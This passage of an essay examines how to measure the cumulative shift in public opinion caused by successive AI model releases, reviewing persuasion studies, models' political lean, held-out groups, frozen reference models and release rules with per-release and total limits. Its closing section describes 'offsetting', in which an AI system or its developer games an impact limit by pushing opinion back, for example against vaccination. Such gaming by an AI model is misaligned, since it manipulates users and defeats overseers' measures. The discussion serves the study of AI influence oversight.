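A separate test on the same participants lasted longer. Before the main experiment, the researchers paid them to discuss social media and mental health with a chatbot, which argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the other half both sides. The one-sided chatbot moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later. The effect was between 0.06 and 0.08 in the following weeks and 0.03 at the last survey, about nine weeks after the researchers removed the one-sided instruction. The last estimate has a standard error of 0.043, so the effect may have vanished or may still have been as large as it was at three weeks.

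The effect on participants' belief that scientists consider social media harmful lasted longer than the average effect across the five questions. The belief was still about 0.1 standard deviations lower after eight weeks. Claims about what experts think may influence people for longer than the general argument does, though with five questions, one effect could last longest by chance.

Two larger projects followed up with people after openly persuasive conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk about political issues with one of 19 models, and a month later recontacted some of those who had talked to GPT-4o. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters, and followed up five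 to ten months later.

| Conversation | Effect at first | Effect later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media and mental health | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks | about 60 percent |
| Social media and mental health | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.03 after about nine weeks | about 16 percent |
| UK political issues, with GPT-4o | not comparable in units | one month | 36 to 42 percent |
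| UK policies, AI against human persuaders | 12.9 percentage points | 1.9 points after five to ten months | about 15 percent |

These results matter for accumulation because a fading effect limits its own total. Suppose someone has one persuasive conversation a month, each conversation moves them by p points, and a fraction r of any shift survives each month. Their opinion then settles at a total shift of

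p / (1 − r)

If 40 percent of the effect survives each month, the total settles at about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation, however many years the conversations continue. If 90 percent survives, the total settles at ten times the effect of one conversation.

The first of these cases looks closer to the data, but it doesn't quite fit the long follow-up. If 60 percent of an effect disappeared every month, only 1 percent would remain after five months, but the researchers found about 15 percent. Perhaps most of the shift fades within weeks and a small part lasts. If that part were permanent and every conversation added to it, twelve monthly conversations that each moved someone by ten points would produce a lasting shift of about 18 points. That estimate is surely too high, because someone who has already heard an argument eleven times has less to learn from it.

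An experiment that repeated the same kind of persuasion for a year would settle whether effects accumulate better than any calculation. The closest work so far is *Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of conversations in which people discussed the same topic, such as climate change, with the same AI model over only four weeks. *Talk2AI* notes that existing studies often measure attitudes only once, straight after a single conversation.

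### Whether successive models lean the same way

A constant lean can keep shifting users' opinions without showing up in comparisons between models, so the direction of the lean matters as well as any change in it. The evidence suggests that most models lean left and that newer ones often lean left less strongly.

*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models with role-played political scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, had a slightly conservative average that was not distinguishable from zero. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models leaned left on three tests. On one of those tests, GPT-4o and its successor GPT-5 both scored between −1.10 and −1.18 on a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right).

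That paper also gives a reason to be careful with such scores. When the prompt said a conservative Republican was asking, the models' answers moved right about eight times as far as they moved left when it said a progressive Democrat was asking. Without this information, a model may answer a political questionnaire as if a left-leaning researcher had sent it, so its ordinary users could get different answers from the ones in the audit.

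OpenAI's models have the longest record, and the political shifts in it don't all go in the same direction. Euronews (2025) describes a Chinese study that asked ChatGPT models the 62 questions of the Political Compass, an online political test, more than 3,000 times each. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved significantly to the right over time, although their answers stayed on the libertarian left. But *Identifying the sources of ideological bias in GPT models through linguistic variation* (2024) found GPT-4 more liberal than GPT-3.5 on abortion, in Swedish, Polish and English. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (Aksoy, Weber and colleagues, 2026) compared models from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4 and GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and found the newer ones less left-leaning overall.

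*Changing Tunes*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. The answers stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, and the shifts often coincided with new releases. This is the closest match to the pattern of small steps in one direction, because it covers several companies at once. But the shifts were small, and 36 weeks is a short time.

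Taken together, these results describe a situation that a comparison with the previous model could easily misrepresent. Suppose a new model leans left by 20 points on some scale and its predecessor leaned left by 25. The comparison shows a five-point move to the right. Users of the new model may still be moving left, only more slowly than before. (This assumes that the middle of the test matches the opinions of the people using the model, which nobody designed these tests to ensure.)

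Changes can also affect one group of users and leave the average almost unchanged. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) reports tests in which scripted users revealed their politics in small talk and then asked Grok about abortion. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), counting refusals as 5, the average fell by only 0.38, from 5.10 for Grok 3 in February 2026 to 4.72 for Grok 4.3 in July. But with strongly liberal users, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 when it took a position, while Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 at the three points in the conversation. With conservative users, both versions mostly took the user's side. If a population switched from Grok 3 to Grok 4.3, strongly liberal users would go from hearing their own views to hearing mild opposition, while conservative users would mostly still hear their own.

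Political slant can also change without a new model. In 2025 the New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok using system prompts xAI had given it at different times. Answers to more than half the questions moved right between May and 11 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Four days later, xAI brought back an earlier prompt. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked several chatbots daily before the 2026 midterms. Most changed little after the first day, but Mistral's answers shifted noticeably after a change to its system in the middle of the month.

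Even-handedness shows no steady trend either. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, measured whether models use the same tone for matched left-wing and right-wing subjects, such as Obama and Reagan. A higher score means more consistent treatment. Scores went up and down across releases from the main American developers. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 47.4 percent and Grok 4.3 scored 25.2 percent.

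Persuasiveness can also change from one version to the next, and the evidence for this includes measured effects on people's opinions. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues included two models that OpenAI called GPT-4o. The version from August 2024 moved opinion by 8.62 percentage points and the version from March 2025 by 11.76. In a direct comparison, they differed by 3.5 points. Because the two models are about the same size, the researchers attribute the gap to differences in training after the initial stage.

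This result also shows that comparing versions can detect a change if it is large enough. But the researchers had told both models to persuade, so the 3.5 points measure how much more persuasive the later model was on request. The difference in everyday conversations was probably much smaller.

### AI-edited posts on a social network

People can also pass on a model's slant without discussing politics with it. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite experiments in which writing with a slanted model's help changed the opinions people expressed, sometimes without their noticing. The edited text then reaches readers who may never use a chatbot.

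In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) measured this slant and then simulated its spread. They asked nine language models to turn people's arguments into social media posts, or to improve posts people had written, while keeping the original meaning. The resulting posts tended to lean in a consistent direction on each topic, for example towards gun control and against atheism. Models from different companies leaned in largely similar directions, possibly because they learned from much of the same text. Switching between companies would therefore probably do little to cancel the effect.

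The simulation gives every user an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour). At each step, user i updates it as follows:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ yⱼ(t)

Here xᵢ(0) is user i's starting opinion, and λᵢ (lambda) is their stubbornness, the weight they keep giving that opinion. The rest of the weight goes to the posts of the people they follow. Wᵢⱼ is the influence of user j on user i, and yⱼ(t) is the opinion that appears in j's post. This is j's real opinion if j writes without AI, or that opinion as shifted by the AI if j uses AI to edit the post.

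The researchers ran this simulation on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users with 1.7 million links between them. They took the AI's shift from their measurements of Gemma 3, an open model from Google. In the main simulations of opinion on abortion, average stubbornness was 0.3 and 40 percent of users started in favour. They varied the share of users who edited their posts with AI. They ran each simulation for 100 steps and repeated it 20 times with different random draws.

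Average opinion moved in the direction of the AI's slant and then settled at a new level. When 60 percent of users edited their posts with AI, the shift was up to 8.9 times as large as the average change the AI would make by editing everyone's starting opinion once. The shift was largest when users were not very stubborn, starting opinions were almost evenly balanced, and the AI favoured the smaller side.

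A simpler version of the model shows why the shift grows and why it stops. Suppose everyone uses AI, everyone is equally stubborn, and people who follow each other have equal influence on each other. Let the AI pull every opinion part of the way towards a fixed point, keeping a share m of the original. The final shift in the average is then

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × one-off bias

For example, if a population's average opinion starts at 0.45, its stubbornness is 0.3, and an AI moves each post one tenth of the way towards 0.65 (so m is 0.9), the one-off bias is 0.02. Average opinion rises to 0.464 after one step and 0.473 after two, because people respond to edited posts, then write new posts that the AI also edits. It stops rising at about 0.488, where the pull of people's starting opinions balances the pull of the edited posts. The total shift is 0.038, nearly twice the one-off bias.

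The limit therefore depends on the assumption that users never stop giving weight to the opinion they started with. That is reasonable over a few months, but over ten years people forget why they once held a view, and new users join whose starting opinions already reflect what they have read. If starting opinions moved too, average opinion could keep drifting towards the AI's position past the point where it settles in this model. Tsirtsis and colleagues simulated a variant in which stubbornness and the use of AI change over time, but no one has observed a shift of this kind on a real network.

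Under the model's assumptions, a new version of the AI with the same slant would leave average opinion where the previous version had moved it. A version with a stronger slant would move average opinion to a new level, where it would settle again.

Models may also learn from text that earlier models wrote. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) tested this by training models in a chain, each learning from text that included the output of earlier ones. Their tweets remained political but became less partisan, partly because more of them were neutral. This is some evidence that training on AI text weakens a slant. But the chain had no human readers, so the study did not test whether people adopt a model's views and pass them on to the next model through their own writing.

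### Total drift across a population

No study has measured the total change in a population's opinions across successive AI releases. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* comes closest. It tracks the political slant of the same people's online comments before and after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, and finds that liberal and conservative commenters moved further apart in their positions but became less hostile.

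This measures change against a time before the first popular chatbot, which is the right kind of baseline for drift. But it covers only one release and only what people chose to post. ChatGPT's effect is also hard to isolate because the baseline period, September to November 2022, included the US midterm campaign, and political arguments online may well change after an election even without a chatbot.

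Researchers who want to do better for later releases have already lost some of the data. Metaxa and Engler point out that nobody can find out afterwards how a chatbot would have answered a question last year if no one asked it then. Timoneda could compare two versions of Grok only because he had saved the conversations with Grok 3, which is no longer available. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) preserved many models' answers but did not study how they affected users. The paper suggests showing the saved answers to participants in a later experiment. That could measure how persuasive the text is to people now, but the participants will already have lived through the election and two more years of chatbot use.

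## Fixed anchors and what each can measure

A fixed anchor is a baseline that stays the same from one release to the next. Developers and researchers could use four: opinion surveys from before people had AI assistants, a non-AI condition in every trial, an old model kept for comparison, and a group of people who don't receive the new models. Each holds something different constant, and none measures cumulative drift directly.

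### Opinion surveys from before AI assistants

Pollsters had been asking some political questions for decades when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they can still ask the same ones. If 40 percent of people supported a policy in a 2022 survey and 48 percent support it now, opinion has moved by eight points, whatever developers found in their tests in between.

This is the starting-state baseline. As in the grid environments, its flaw is that it counts every change regardless of cause. Wars, recessions and elections also move opinion. American support for same-sex marriage more than doubled between the mid-1990s and 2022, before chatbots could have had much influence on it.

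Average opinion can change when nobody changes their mind. Suppose that over four years 6 percent of the electorate dies and the same number of young people reach voting age. If the new voters are 20 points more likely to support the policy than the people who died, overall support rises by 1.2 points. A panel survey avoids this by questioning the same people each time. But the panel has to predate November 2022, and some of its members will have dropped out since.

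Analysts can try to subtract other influences. If support had risen by half a point a year for a decade before 2022, they might expect another two points by 2026 and look for a new cause only for the other six. But that cause may not be AI, and few opinions change at a steady rate for long. Analysts could also check whether opinion has moved more among heavy AI users than among people who rarely use it. But heavy users may differ in age, work and reading habits, so the same events may affect them differently.

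Old surveys are cheap to use because the interviews are already paid for, but nobody can add respondents to them. A 2022 survey of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points on an evenly divided question. Even if a new survey reached a million people, the comparison could reliably detect only shifts of about 4.4 points or more. Comparisons are also limited to the questions the old survey asked, and the meaning of those questions can change. For example, if the defence budget has doubled since the old survey, people asked "Should the government spend more on defence?" are now judging a much higher level of spending.

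Another objection is that this anchor treats one year's opinions as the standard. People in 2022 were not especially wise, and calling every later change "drift" implies that something went wrong even when people changed their minds because they learned something.

The usual reply is that a reference point need not be a target. Surveyors measure a mountain's height from sea level without implying that the mountain should be lower. Krakovna similarly said of impact penalties that a baseline describes the default, whether or not it is good. Choosing a different starting year also changes every later reading by the same amount, so it does not affect the measured change between later years. If support was 43 percent in 2019 and 40 percent in 2022, today's 48 percent is a rise of either five points or eight, but the rise since last year is the same either way. The starting year does affect the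 size of the total change, and sometimes its direction, so analysts should report the total from more than one starting year.

This reply is convincing as long as people use the number only to describe what has happened. If a developer adjusted its models to bring the number back to zero, the models would have to argue against whatever people had learned from events, which would be interference.

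### A non-AI condition in every trial

A developer can instead give the comparison group the same activity in every trial, for example by having it read the same flashcards, as in Google's design. Each trial then measures the effect of talking to the new model rather than reading the flashcards. That effect includes the persuasion the new model shares with its predecessor, which cancels out when the developer compares only those two models.

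The trial's result doesn't include cumulative drift, because everyone in the trial has already lived with the earlier models. If those models changed people's opinions permanently, the change is present in both groups and cancels out when the groups are compared.

The same problem makes a series of such trials hard to interpret. If the measured effect falls from six points to three over several releases, the models may have become less persuasive, or earlier models may already have moved opinion most of the way, as in the example of identical models.

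Keeping AI out of the non-AI condition is also becoming harder. Google now shows AI-written summaries above many search results, so people who are told to use a search engine may read a model's answer anyway. Cards written by people avoid this, but they go out of date. If a card about energy prices is convincing in 2025 and stale in 2028, the model will look more persuasive in 2028 only because the card has become worse. Rewriting the cards changes the anchor, so the best solution is probably to run one trial with both the old and new sets, measure the difference between them, and only then retire the old set.

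This requires a moderate number of extra participants. A developer who already tests two models, each on 5,000 people, needs another 5,000 to read the cards. But these trials usually last less than an hour, so they measure the effect of a single conversation, not of months of use.

Participants in these trials often rate their opinions before the conversation or the cards. If the developer asks the same questions in every trial, those first ratings also form a small opinion survey at no extra cost. Like any survey, it mixes AI's influence with everything else that affects opinion, and people who take part in online studies for money may use chatbots more than most people do.

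### A frozen reference model

A frozen reference model is an old model that a developer keeps unchanged and tests again beside each new one. If each of nine successive releases shifts opinion by one point more than its predecessor, comparing the tenth model directly with the first should show a difference of about nine points. This single comparison measures the total drift more precisely than adding up nine noisy results. It also works for output slant, where the developer only has to put the same questions to both models.

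The developer has to freeze the system prompt, the settings and any search tool as well as the model itself. A model's name is not enough to identify it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) sorted 129 models from a public rating site by whether they could change. Thirty-three were dated versions that companies describe as fixed, and 73 had published weights. The paper excluded the other 23 because their names could refer to different models at different times.

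A company may also retire the old model, as happened with Grok 3. Models with published weights are safer references because anyone can keep a copy. Saved answers also remain available after a model is retired, but a participant who objects to one gets no reply, so they can't replace the old model in a test of conversations.

An old model also becomes out of date. One from 2023 has no information about the 2026 elections, so a new model may be more persuasive on that subject simply because it has the facts. The developer can limit the test to older controversies such as abortion or the minimum wage. That keeps the comparison fair but leaves out new issues, on which many people haven't yet made up their minds.

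Even comparing a new model with a perfectly preserved old one doesn't measure cumulative drift, because both groups in the trial have already had years of exposure to other models. If the first and tenth models are identical, the comparison shows a difference of zero, however far the models in between have moved the population's opinions.

### Judges who became harsher

People's judgements of an unchanged model can also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The researchers studied 1,260,967 votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of fixed model versions.

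For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, a large increase compared with the average share of 17.1 percent over the whole period. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a simple comparison. The share rose in all of them, and overall it rose from 15.5 to 23.3 percent.

Harder prompts don't explain this, because the share also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with a single question. A change in who was voting doesn't fully explain it either, because among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the same voter's share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. The researchers identified voters by network address, so some "voters" may be several people. Newcomers also became harsher, as their first vote was 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each month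 later they arrived.

A model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 percent against one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers about as often at the end of the period as at the beginning. The researchers attribute this to people's standards rising as AI improved, but the data can't rule out other influences that grew over the same months.

Choices between two answers were more stable. In 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. Its share had fallen by several points during 2023, when there were far fewer votes, so the evidence for stability comes mainly from 2024.

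Someone who tracked each model separately would have concluded that 17 of the 18 most frequently judged models had got worse, although none had changed. The share of "both are bad" votes for these 18 models rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers then subtracted the monthly rise estimated from pairs that did not include it, which reduced the average to 0.19 points. A set of frozen models can therefore correct for changing judges, at least when the change affects all models about equally.

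These voters were judging quality, but a developer who asks people whether an answer is politically biased could have a worse version of this problem, because the models may have changed the judges. Suppose readers in 2023 rate a model's answers as neutral. Over the next three years, the readers and the developer's models both move five points to the left. The readers will rate the newest model as neutral too, and the developer will report no change in slant. If the developer also shows them the 2023 answers, they will rate those as five points to the right. The developer can then tell that the readers' idea of neutral has moved, but not whether AI moved it.

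AI graders don't remove the difficulty, because a new grader may score the same answers differently from the old one. The developer would have to freeze the grader too, or rescore the old answers with the new one.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu recommend reporting scores against both a fixed standard and the current one, because some of the change in standards may reflect what users now need. That seems right for political slant too. A developer could report how far an answer is from what readers considered neutral in 2023 and from what they consider neutral now, without deciding which group of readers was right.

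### How online services measure many launches together

Online services have faced a similar problem for years. Their teams launch many small changes, test each against the existing version, and then want to know what all the changes did together. Etsy's *Understanding the collective impact of experiments* describes how the online marketplace measures this every quarter:

1. Etsy keeps 8 percent of its traffic out of all experiments. These users don't see the quarter's new features.
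2. Teams test their changes on the other 92 percent, adopt the ones that do well and drop the ones that do badly.
3. At the end of the quarter, Etsy gives a random half of the held-out users all the adopted changes at once.
4. For several weeks, it compares them with the half that still has the old version.

Other companies do something similar. At Facebook, every team measured its last six months of launches together, usually by holding out 1 to 5 percent of users, according to engineer Alex Coleman's *Introducing Holdouts* (2021). Spotify's *What is a Cumulative Holdback Evaluation?* gives the same range, but Spotify compares the held-out users with everyone else instead of splitting the held-out group in two.

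At Etsy, both halves of the held-out group spend the quarter with the old version, so the new features have only a few weeks to affect anyone. That may be long enough to change what people buy, but the test would miss most of an opinion effect that built up slowly over the quarter. In the comparison that Spotify describes, the other users have had each change since its launch, so the result includes whatever effect has accumulated.

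The companies also describe practical difficulties. Etsy has to maintain two versions of its site for months, and some changes to the underlying code can't exist in two versions, so everyone receives them. Teams have to plan their launches around the final comparison. Many of the changes they adopt have no measurable effect, which makes the total noisy. At Spotify, hundreds of teams launch changes at once, and one team that forgets to exclude the held-out users can spoil the comparison.

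### Why single results don't add up

Companies accept these drawbacks because adding up the individual results often gives the wrong total. One reason is that changes affect each other. In a made-up example from Etsy, one team turns the navigation bar orange to make it more noticeable, and another team does the same to the shopping cart icon. Each change helps on its own, but together they may leave shoppers unable to find the orange icon on the orange bar.

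Another reason is the winner's curse. A company launches the changes that did best in their tests, and some of those did well partly by luck. If it then adds up those test results, the total tends to overstate the combined effect of the changes. *Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) studies this bias at Airbnb and proposes a way to correct the total.

Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, gives the size of the bias. If a company launches a feature only when its measured effect is above a threshold k, the average overestimate for a launched feature is

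s × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), where z = (k − Δ) / s

Here Δ is the feature's true effect and s is the standard error of the test. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve below z. Suppose the true effect and the standard error are both one point, and the company launches only features whose measured improvement is statistically significant, meaning above 1.96 points. Then z is 0.96 and the overestimate is about 1.5 points. Ten such features would appear to add up to about 25 points when their true total is 10.

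To correct for this, analysts pull each result towards the average of all tests, pulling noisy results further than precise ones. When Kessler applied this method to Amazon's tests from 2023, the corrected total was 41 percent of the simple sum. The 95 percent confidence interval around the simple sum ran from 97 to 103 percent of its value, so anyone relying on it would have had no reason to suspect such a large error. The correction assumes, among other things, that the tests don't affect each other and that true effects follow a bell curve.

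Some evidence that such corrections work comes from Meta. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) tested a correction on 167 experiments that the company had later repeated on new samples. Measured against the repeat results, the corrected estimates had an average error about 21 percent smaller than the raw ones.

The bias is probably in the opposite direction for opinion. A shop launches the features with the largest measured effects, while an AI developer worried about influence releases the models with the smallest. Some of those models passed because chance made their effect look smaller than it was, so the sum of the published results will understate the total effect.

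Suppose every candidate model moves opinion by one point more than its predecessor, and each test has a standard error of one point. If the developer releases only models whose measured difference from the last one is not statistically significant, the average measured difference among released models is about 0.7 points. After ten releases, the published differences add up to about 7 points, but the true total is 10. If the developer instead releases only models whose measured difference is within one point of zero, the ten results add up to about 2.8 points. This stricter rule would reject more models with large effects if candidates' true effects differed, but here they are all the same, so the rule selects only on measurement error.

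A developer could correct for this with methods like Kessler's if it also published the results for rejected models. Datadog, which sells software for such analyses, points out that a correction works on experiments a company has already run and needs no held-out group. But for opinion, even a perfectly corrected sum would leave out the persuasion that continues while each model stays in service. Comparing users with a held-out group can capture that persuasion, because the group's members don't receive it.

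### Held-out groups for opinion

A developer first has to choose what the held-out group will use. If the group keeps using the model from January 2026 while everyone else receives each new release, the comparison measures the effect of the releases since January. If the group uses no AI, the comparison measures the effect of using AI during that period. Only the second comparison comes close to measuring cumulative drift, but it is much harder to arrange because a developer can't stop people from using a competitor's chatbot.

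The group also has to exist before the changes it measures. By now, potential members have either used AI models or talked to people who have. A group that starts today can therefore measure drift from now on, but not the drift that has happened since 2022.

A chatbot's arguments also reach the held-out group, through friends and through posts that AI helped to write, so the comparison understates AI's effect. Statisticians call this spillover "interference". Holtz and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reducing Bias from Interference in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* that a randomized experiment gives an unbiased estimate of a total effect only if one person's treatment doesn't affect another person's outcome. On a rental site, for instance, a discount on some flats can draw guests away from the others, so the full-price flats no longer show what would have happened without any discounts.

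A researcher can reduce spillover by holding out whole towns instead of scattered individuals, so that most conversations take place within one group. This makes the estimate less precise, because people in the same town tend to resemble each other. With 100 people in each of 100 towns, a correlation of only 0.02 between people in the same town makes the 10,000 participants about as informative as 3,400 people chosen independently. Some spillover also remains, because people in every town read the same national news and social networks.

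**Volunteers.** An online shop can hold out users without asking them, but a study that keeps people away from AI altogether needs volunteers, and people who will give it up for a year are probably those who use it least. Suppose AI moves heavy users' opinions by ten points and light users' by two, and each group is half of the population, so the average effect is six points. If 80 percent of the volunteers are light users, even a perfectly run experiment on them will find an average effect of only 3.6 points. Even Velez and colleagues, who offered people a chatbot and paid them to use it, enrolled fewer than one in a thousand of the voters they emailed.

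**People who leave.** *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) describes other problems with long experiments. One is survivorship bias, which occurs when the people who remain until the end differ from those who left. In a group without AI, people who need a chatbot for work will probably leave first. Another is that websites often recognize users by cookies, small files stored in the browser, so a user who deletes them can look like a new person and end up in the other group.

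**Sample size.** If a developer with a million users holds out 1 percent, those 10,000 people are enough to detect a shift of about 1.4 points on an evenly divided question, given a much larger comparison group. But unlike a shop, which can record every purchase, a developer has to survey users to learn their opinions. If only 5 percent of the held-out users respond, the smallest detectable shift rises to about 6.3 points. Spotify recommends statistical methods that reduce the noise, including one that uses each person's answer from before the experiment. If old and new answers have a correlation of 0.8, this method lowers the detectable shift to about 3.8 points.

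**Harm to participants.** Keeping people away from AI for several years could deprive them of help with their job, studies or health, whereas keeping them on last quarter's version of a shop does little harm. Spotify describes a similar tension with ordinary features and says that most teams set a maximum duration and refresh the group from time to time. Doing the same in a study of opinion would defeat much of the purpose, because someone who leaves the group after six months can help measure drift over those six months but not over ten years.

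The developer could use a narrower exclusion, giving held-out users every new model but sending their political questions to an old one. They would lose hardly anything useful, so the group could continue for years. However, this design would measure only the drift that comes from political questions, and would miss any slant in a new model's answers about history, crime or schools.

### One population, several readings

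Suppose 40 percent of a country supported some policy in 2022, before AI assistants were common. Since then, events have raised support by three points and AI has raised it by five. The latest release accounts for half a point of those five. Everyone uses AI except a small held-out group that has never used it. AI has still raised support in that group by two points, through friends and social media.

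Support is therefore 48 percent in the population and 45 percent in the held-out group. If the developer had kept the previous model in service, support among users would be 47.5 percent. In a world without AI, it would be 43 percent.

| Comparison | Levels of support | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| New model with its predecessor | 48 and 47.5 percent | 0.5 points |
| Today with the 2022 survey | 48 and 40 percent | 8 points |
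| AI users with the held-out group | 48 and 45 percent | 3 points |
| The world with AI and the world without it | 48 and 43 percent | 5 points, the true drift |

Although all three measurements are correct, none of them gives the true drift, even with no sampling error. The survey also includes the three points that events caused. The held-out comparison leaves out the two points of spillover. The comparison with the previous model includes only the latest half-point.

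These numbers don't determine the result of a trial comparing chatbot users with card readers. If people keep the opinions that AI gave them, card readers will be almost as supportive as chatbot users, and the trial will show little effect. If those opinions fade quickly without further conversations, the measured effect will be larger. Comparison with a frozen reference model has the same limitation, because the result depends on how today's population would respond to the old model.

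The held-out comparison is not always a minimum for AI's effect, nor the survey a maximum, although 5 lies between 3 and 8 here. The survey result is too high in this case because events pushed opinion in the same direction as AI. If events had instead lowered support by five points, the survey would show no change, although AI had still caused a rise of five. The held-out comparison would still give 3, because events affect both groups. It could be too high in other circumstances, for instance if people in the held-out group reacted against their friends' new opinions.

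To recover the true drift, a researcher would have to measure the spillover separately, perhaps by holding out almost everyone in a few towns and only a few people in others. In this example, support among held-out people would be 43 percent in the first kind of town and 45 percent in the second. The two-point difference is the spillover, and adding it to the three-point gap between users and the held-out group gives the true drift of five points. This works only if AI use elsewhere doesn't affect opinion in the first kind of town. If one point of spillover still reached those towns through the national news, support among held-out people there would be 44 percent, and the researcher would estimate a drift of four points.

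## Rules that limit the total as well as the step

A developer can compare each model with its predecessor and still keep track of the total. A release rule that does both might work like this:

1. Before each release, the developer measures how much the new model changes opinion compared with the old one, and rejects the new model if the difference is above a set limit.
2. The developer adds the difference to a running record, and rejects the new model if the total is above a second limit.
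3. Every few releases, the developer checks the record against a fixed anchor, such as a frozen reference model or a held-out group.

If d is the measured difference at each release and s is its standard error, then after k releases the record contains

total = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ

standard error = √(s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²)

The record should include the standard error, which grows with every release. An occasional direct comparison with a frozen reference model can correct the record because it avoids this build-up. A held-out group can also reveal shifts that the record leaves out. If the record shows a shift of one point but the held-out comparison shows four, and chance can't explain the gap, most of the shift probably happened between tests.

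The developer can correct the record after a check but shouldn't reset it to zero. Resetting it, as Krakovna's hybrid baseline does after each reward, would make the whole allowance available again.

Most parts of this rule exist in published work. Agents with a stepwise penalty pay for every deviation, Everson-Stewart and Emerson carried uncertainty along a chain of drug trials, and online services use held-out groups to measure many launches together. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, add a limit on a total. They propose a program that continually estimates the risk from one deployed AI system and adjusts the system to keep that risk within a budget. They divide the expected harm between the system's data (D), hardware (H) and models (M), and require

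R(D) + R(H) + R(M) ≤ B

B is the total budget. The terms are parts of one system, not successive releases, and someone has to define the harm and choose the budget beforehand. Applying such a budget to opinion and to a series of models extends the original proposal, as does combining it with a limit on each release.

### Signed and absolute totals

The developer also has to decide whether steps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose four releases shift opinion by +0.9, −0.9, +0.9 and −0.9 points. The signed total is zero, but the absolute total, which ignores the plus and minus signs, is 3.6 points.

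The signed total is the better estimate of where opinion has ended up, but it can hide a lot of movement along the way. After these four releases opinion is back where it began, but many people may have changed their minds twice, and an election held just after the third release would have come when opinion was 0.9 points from its starting level.

A total of absolute effects never falls, so a limit on it will eventually block every model that has any effect. Ten releases that each shifted opinion by 0.3 points would reach a three-point limit. If the directions of those shifts were random, the signed total would typically be only about one point from zero.

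Sampling error also inflates an absolute total. With a standard error of one point, a test of two identical models will show an average difference of 0.8 points in either direction. Four such tests would add up to about 3.2 points, which would put the developer over a limit of three even if nothing had changed. In a signed total, these errors partly cancel. The absolute total is therefore probably more useful as a published figure than as a limit, unless the developer uses very large samples or corrects for the noise.

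### A limit of one point per release and three in total

Suppose a developer accepts a shift of up to one point per release and a signed total of up to three points, in either direction. For now, assume the measurements are exact. The table shows three releases and two candidates for the fourth.

| Model | Change from its predecessor | Total | Limit of 1 per release | Limit of 3 in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
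| First release | +0.9 | 0.9 | Passes | Passes |
| Second release | +0.9 | 1.8 | Passes | Passes |
| Third release | +0.9 | 2.7 | Passes | Passes |
| Fourth, candidate one | +0.5 | 3.2 | Passes | Fails |
| Fourth, candidate two | −2.0 | 0.7 | Fails | Passes |

Candidate one fails even though it shifts opinion less than any of the three models the developer has released. The developer could keep the third model in service or retrain the candidate until its shift is at most 0.3 points.

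Candidate two pushes opinion back by two points and fails only because of the per-release limit. If the developer limited only the total, releasing this model would leave room for later models to push opinion another 2.3 points in the original direction.

Sampling error makes the limit per release harder to enforce than the limit on the total. With 5,000 people per group, a model identical to its predecessor would appear to break the one-point limit about a third of the time, and a model with a true shift of two points would pass about one time in six. A stricter rule would require the whole 95 percent confidence interval to lie within the limit, as in a non-inferiority trial. For an identical model to pass that test four times out of five, the developer would need about 52,000 people per group. Applying the same standard to the three-point limit, in a direct comparison with a frozen reference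 model, would take about 5,800 per group. A developer with a modest budget could therefore set a loose limit for each release and use most of its participants for occasional checks against the reference model.

### Steering users back

Candidate two may be a case of offsetting, where a system reverses a good effect to reduce its measured impact, as when an agent rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back. Suppose the first three models raised support for a vaccination programme because each explained the evidence better than the last. The developer could make room under the total limit by releasing a model that argues against vaccination. The limit per release would only slow this down, since two releases of −0.9 each would bring the total from 2.7 to 0.9.

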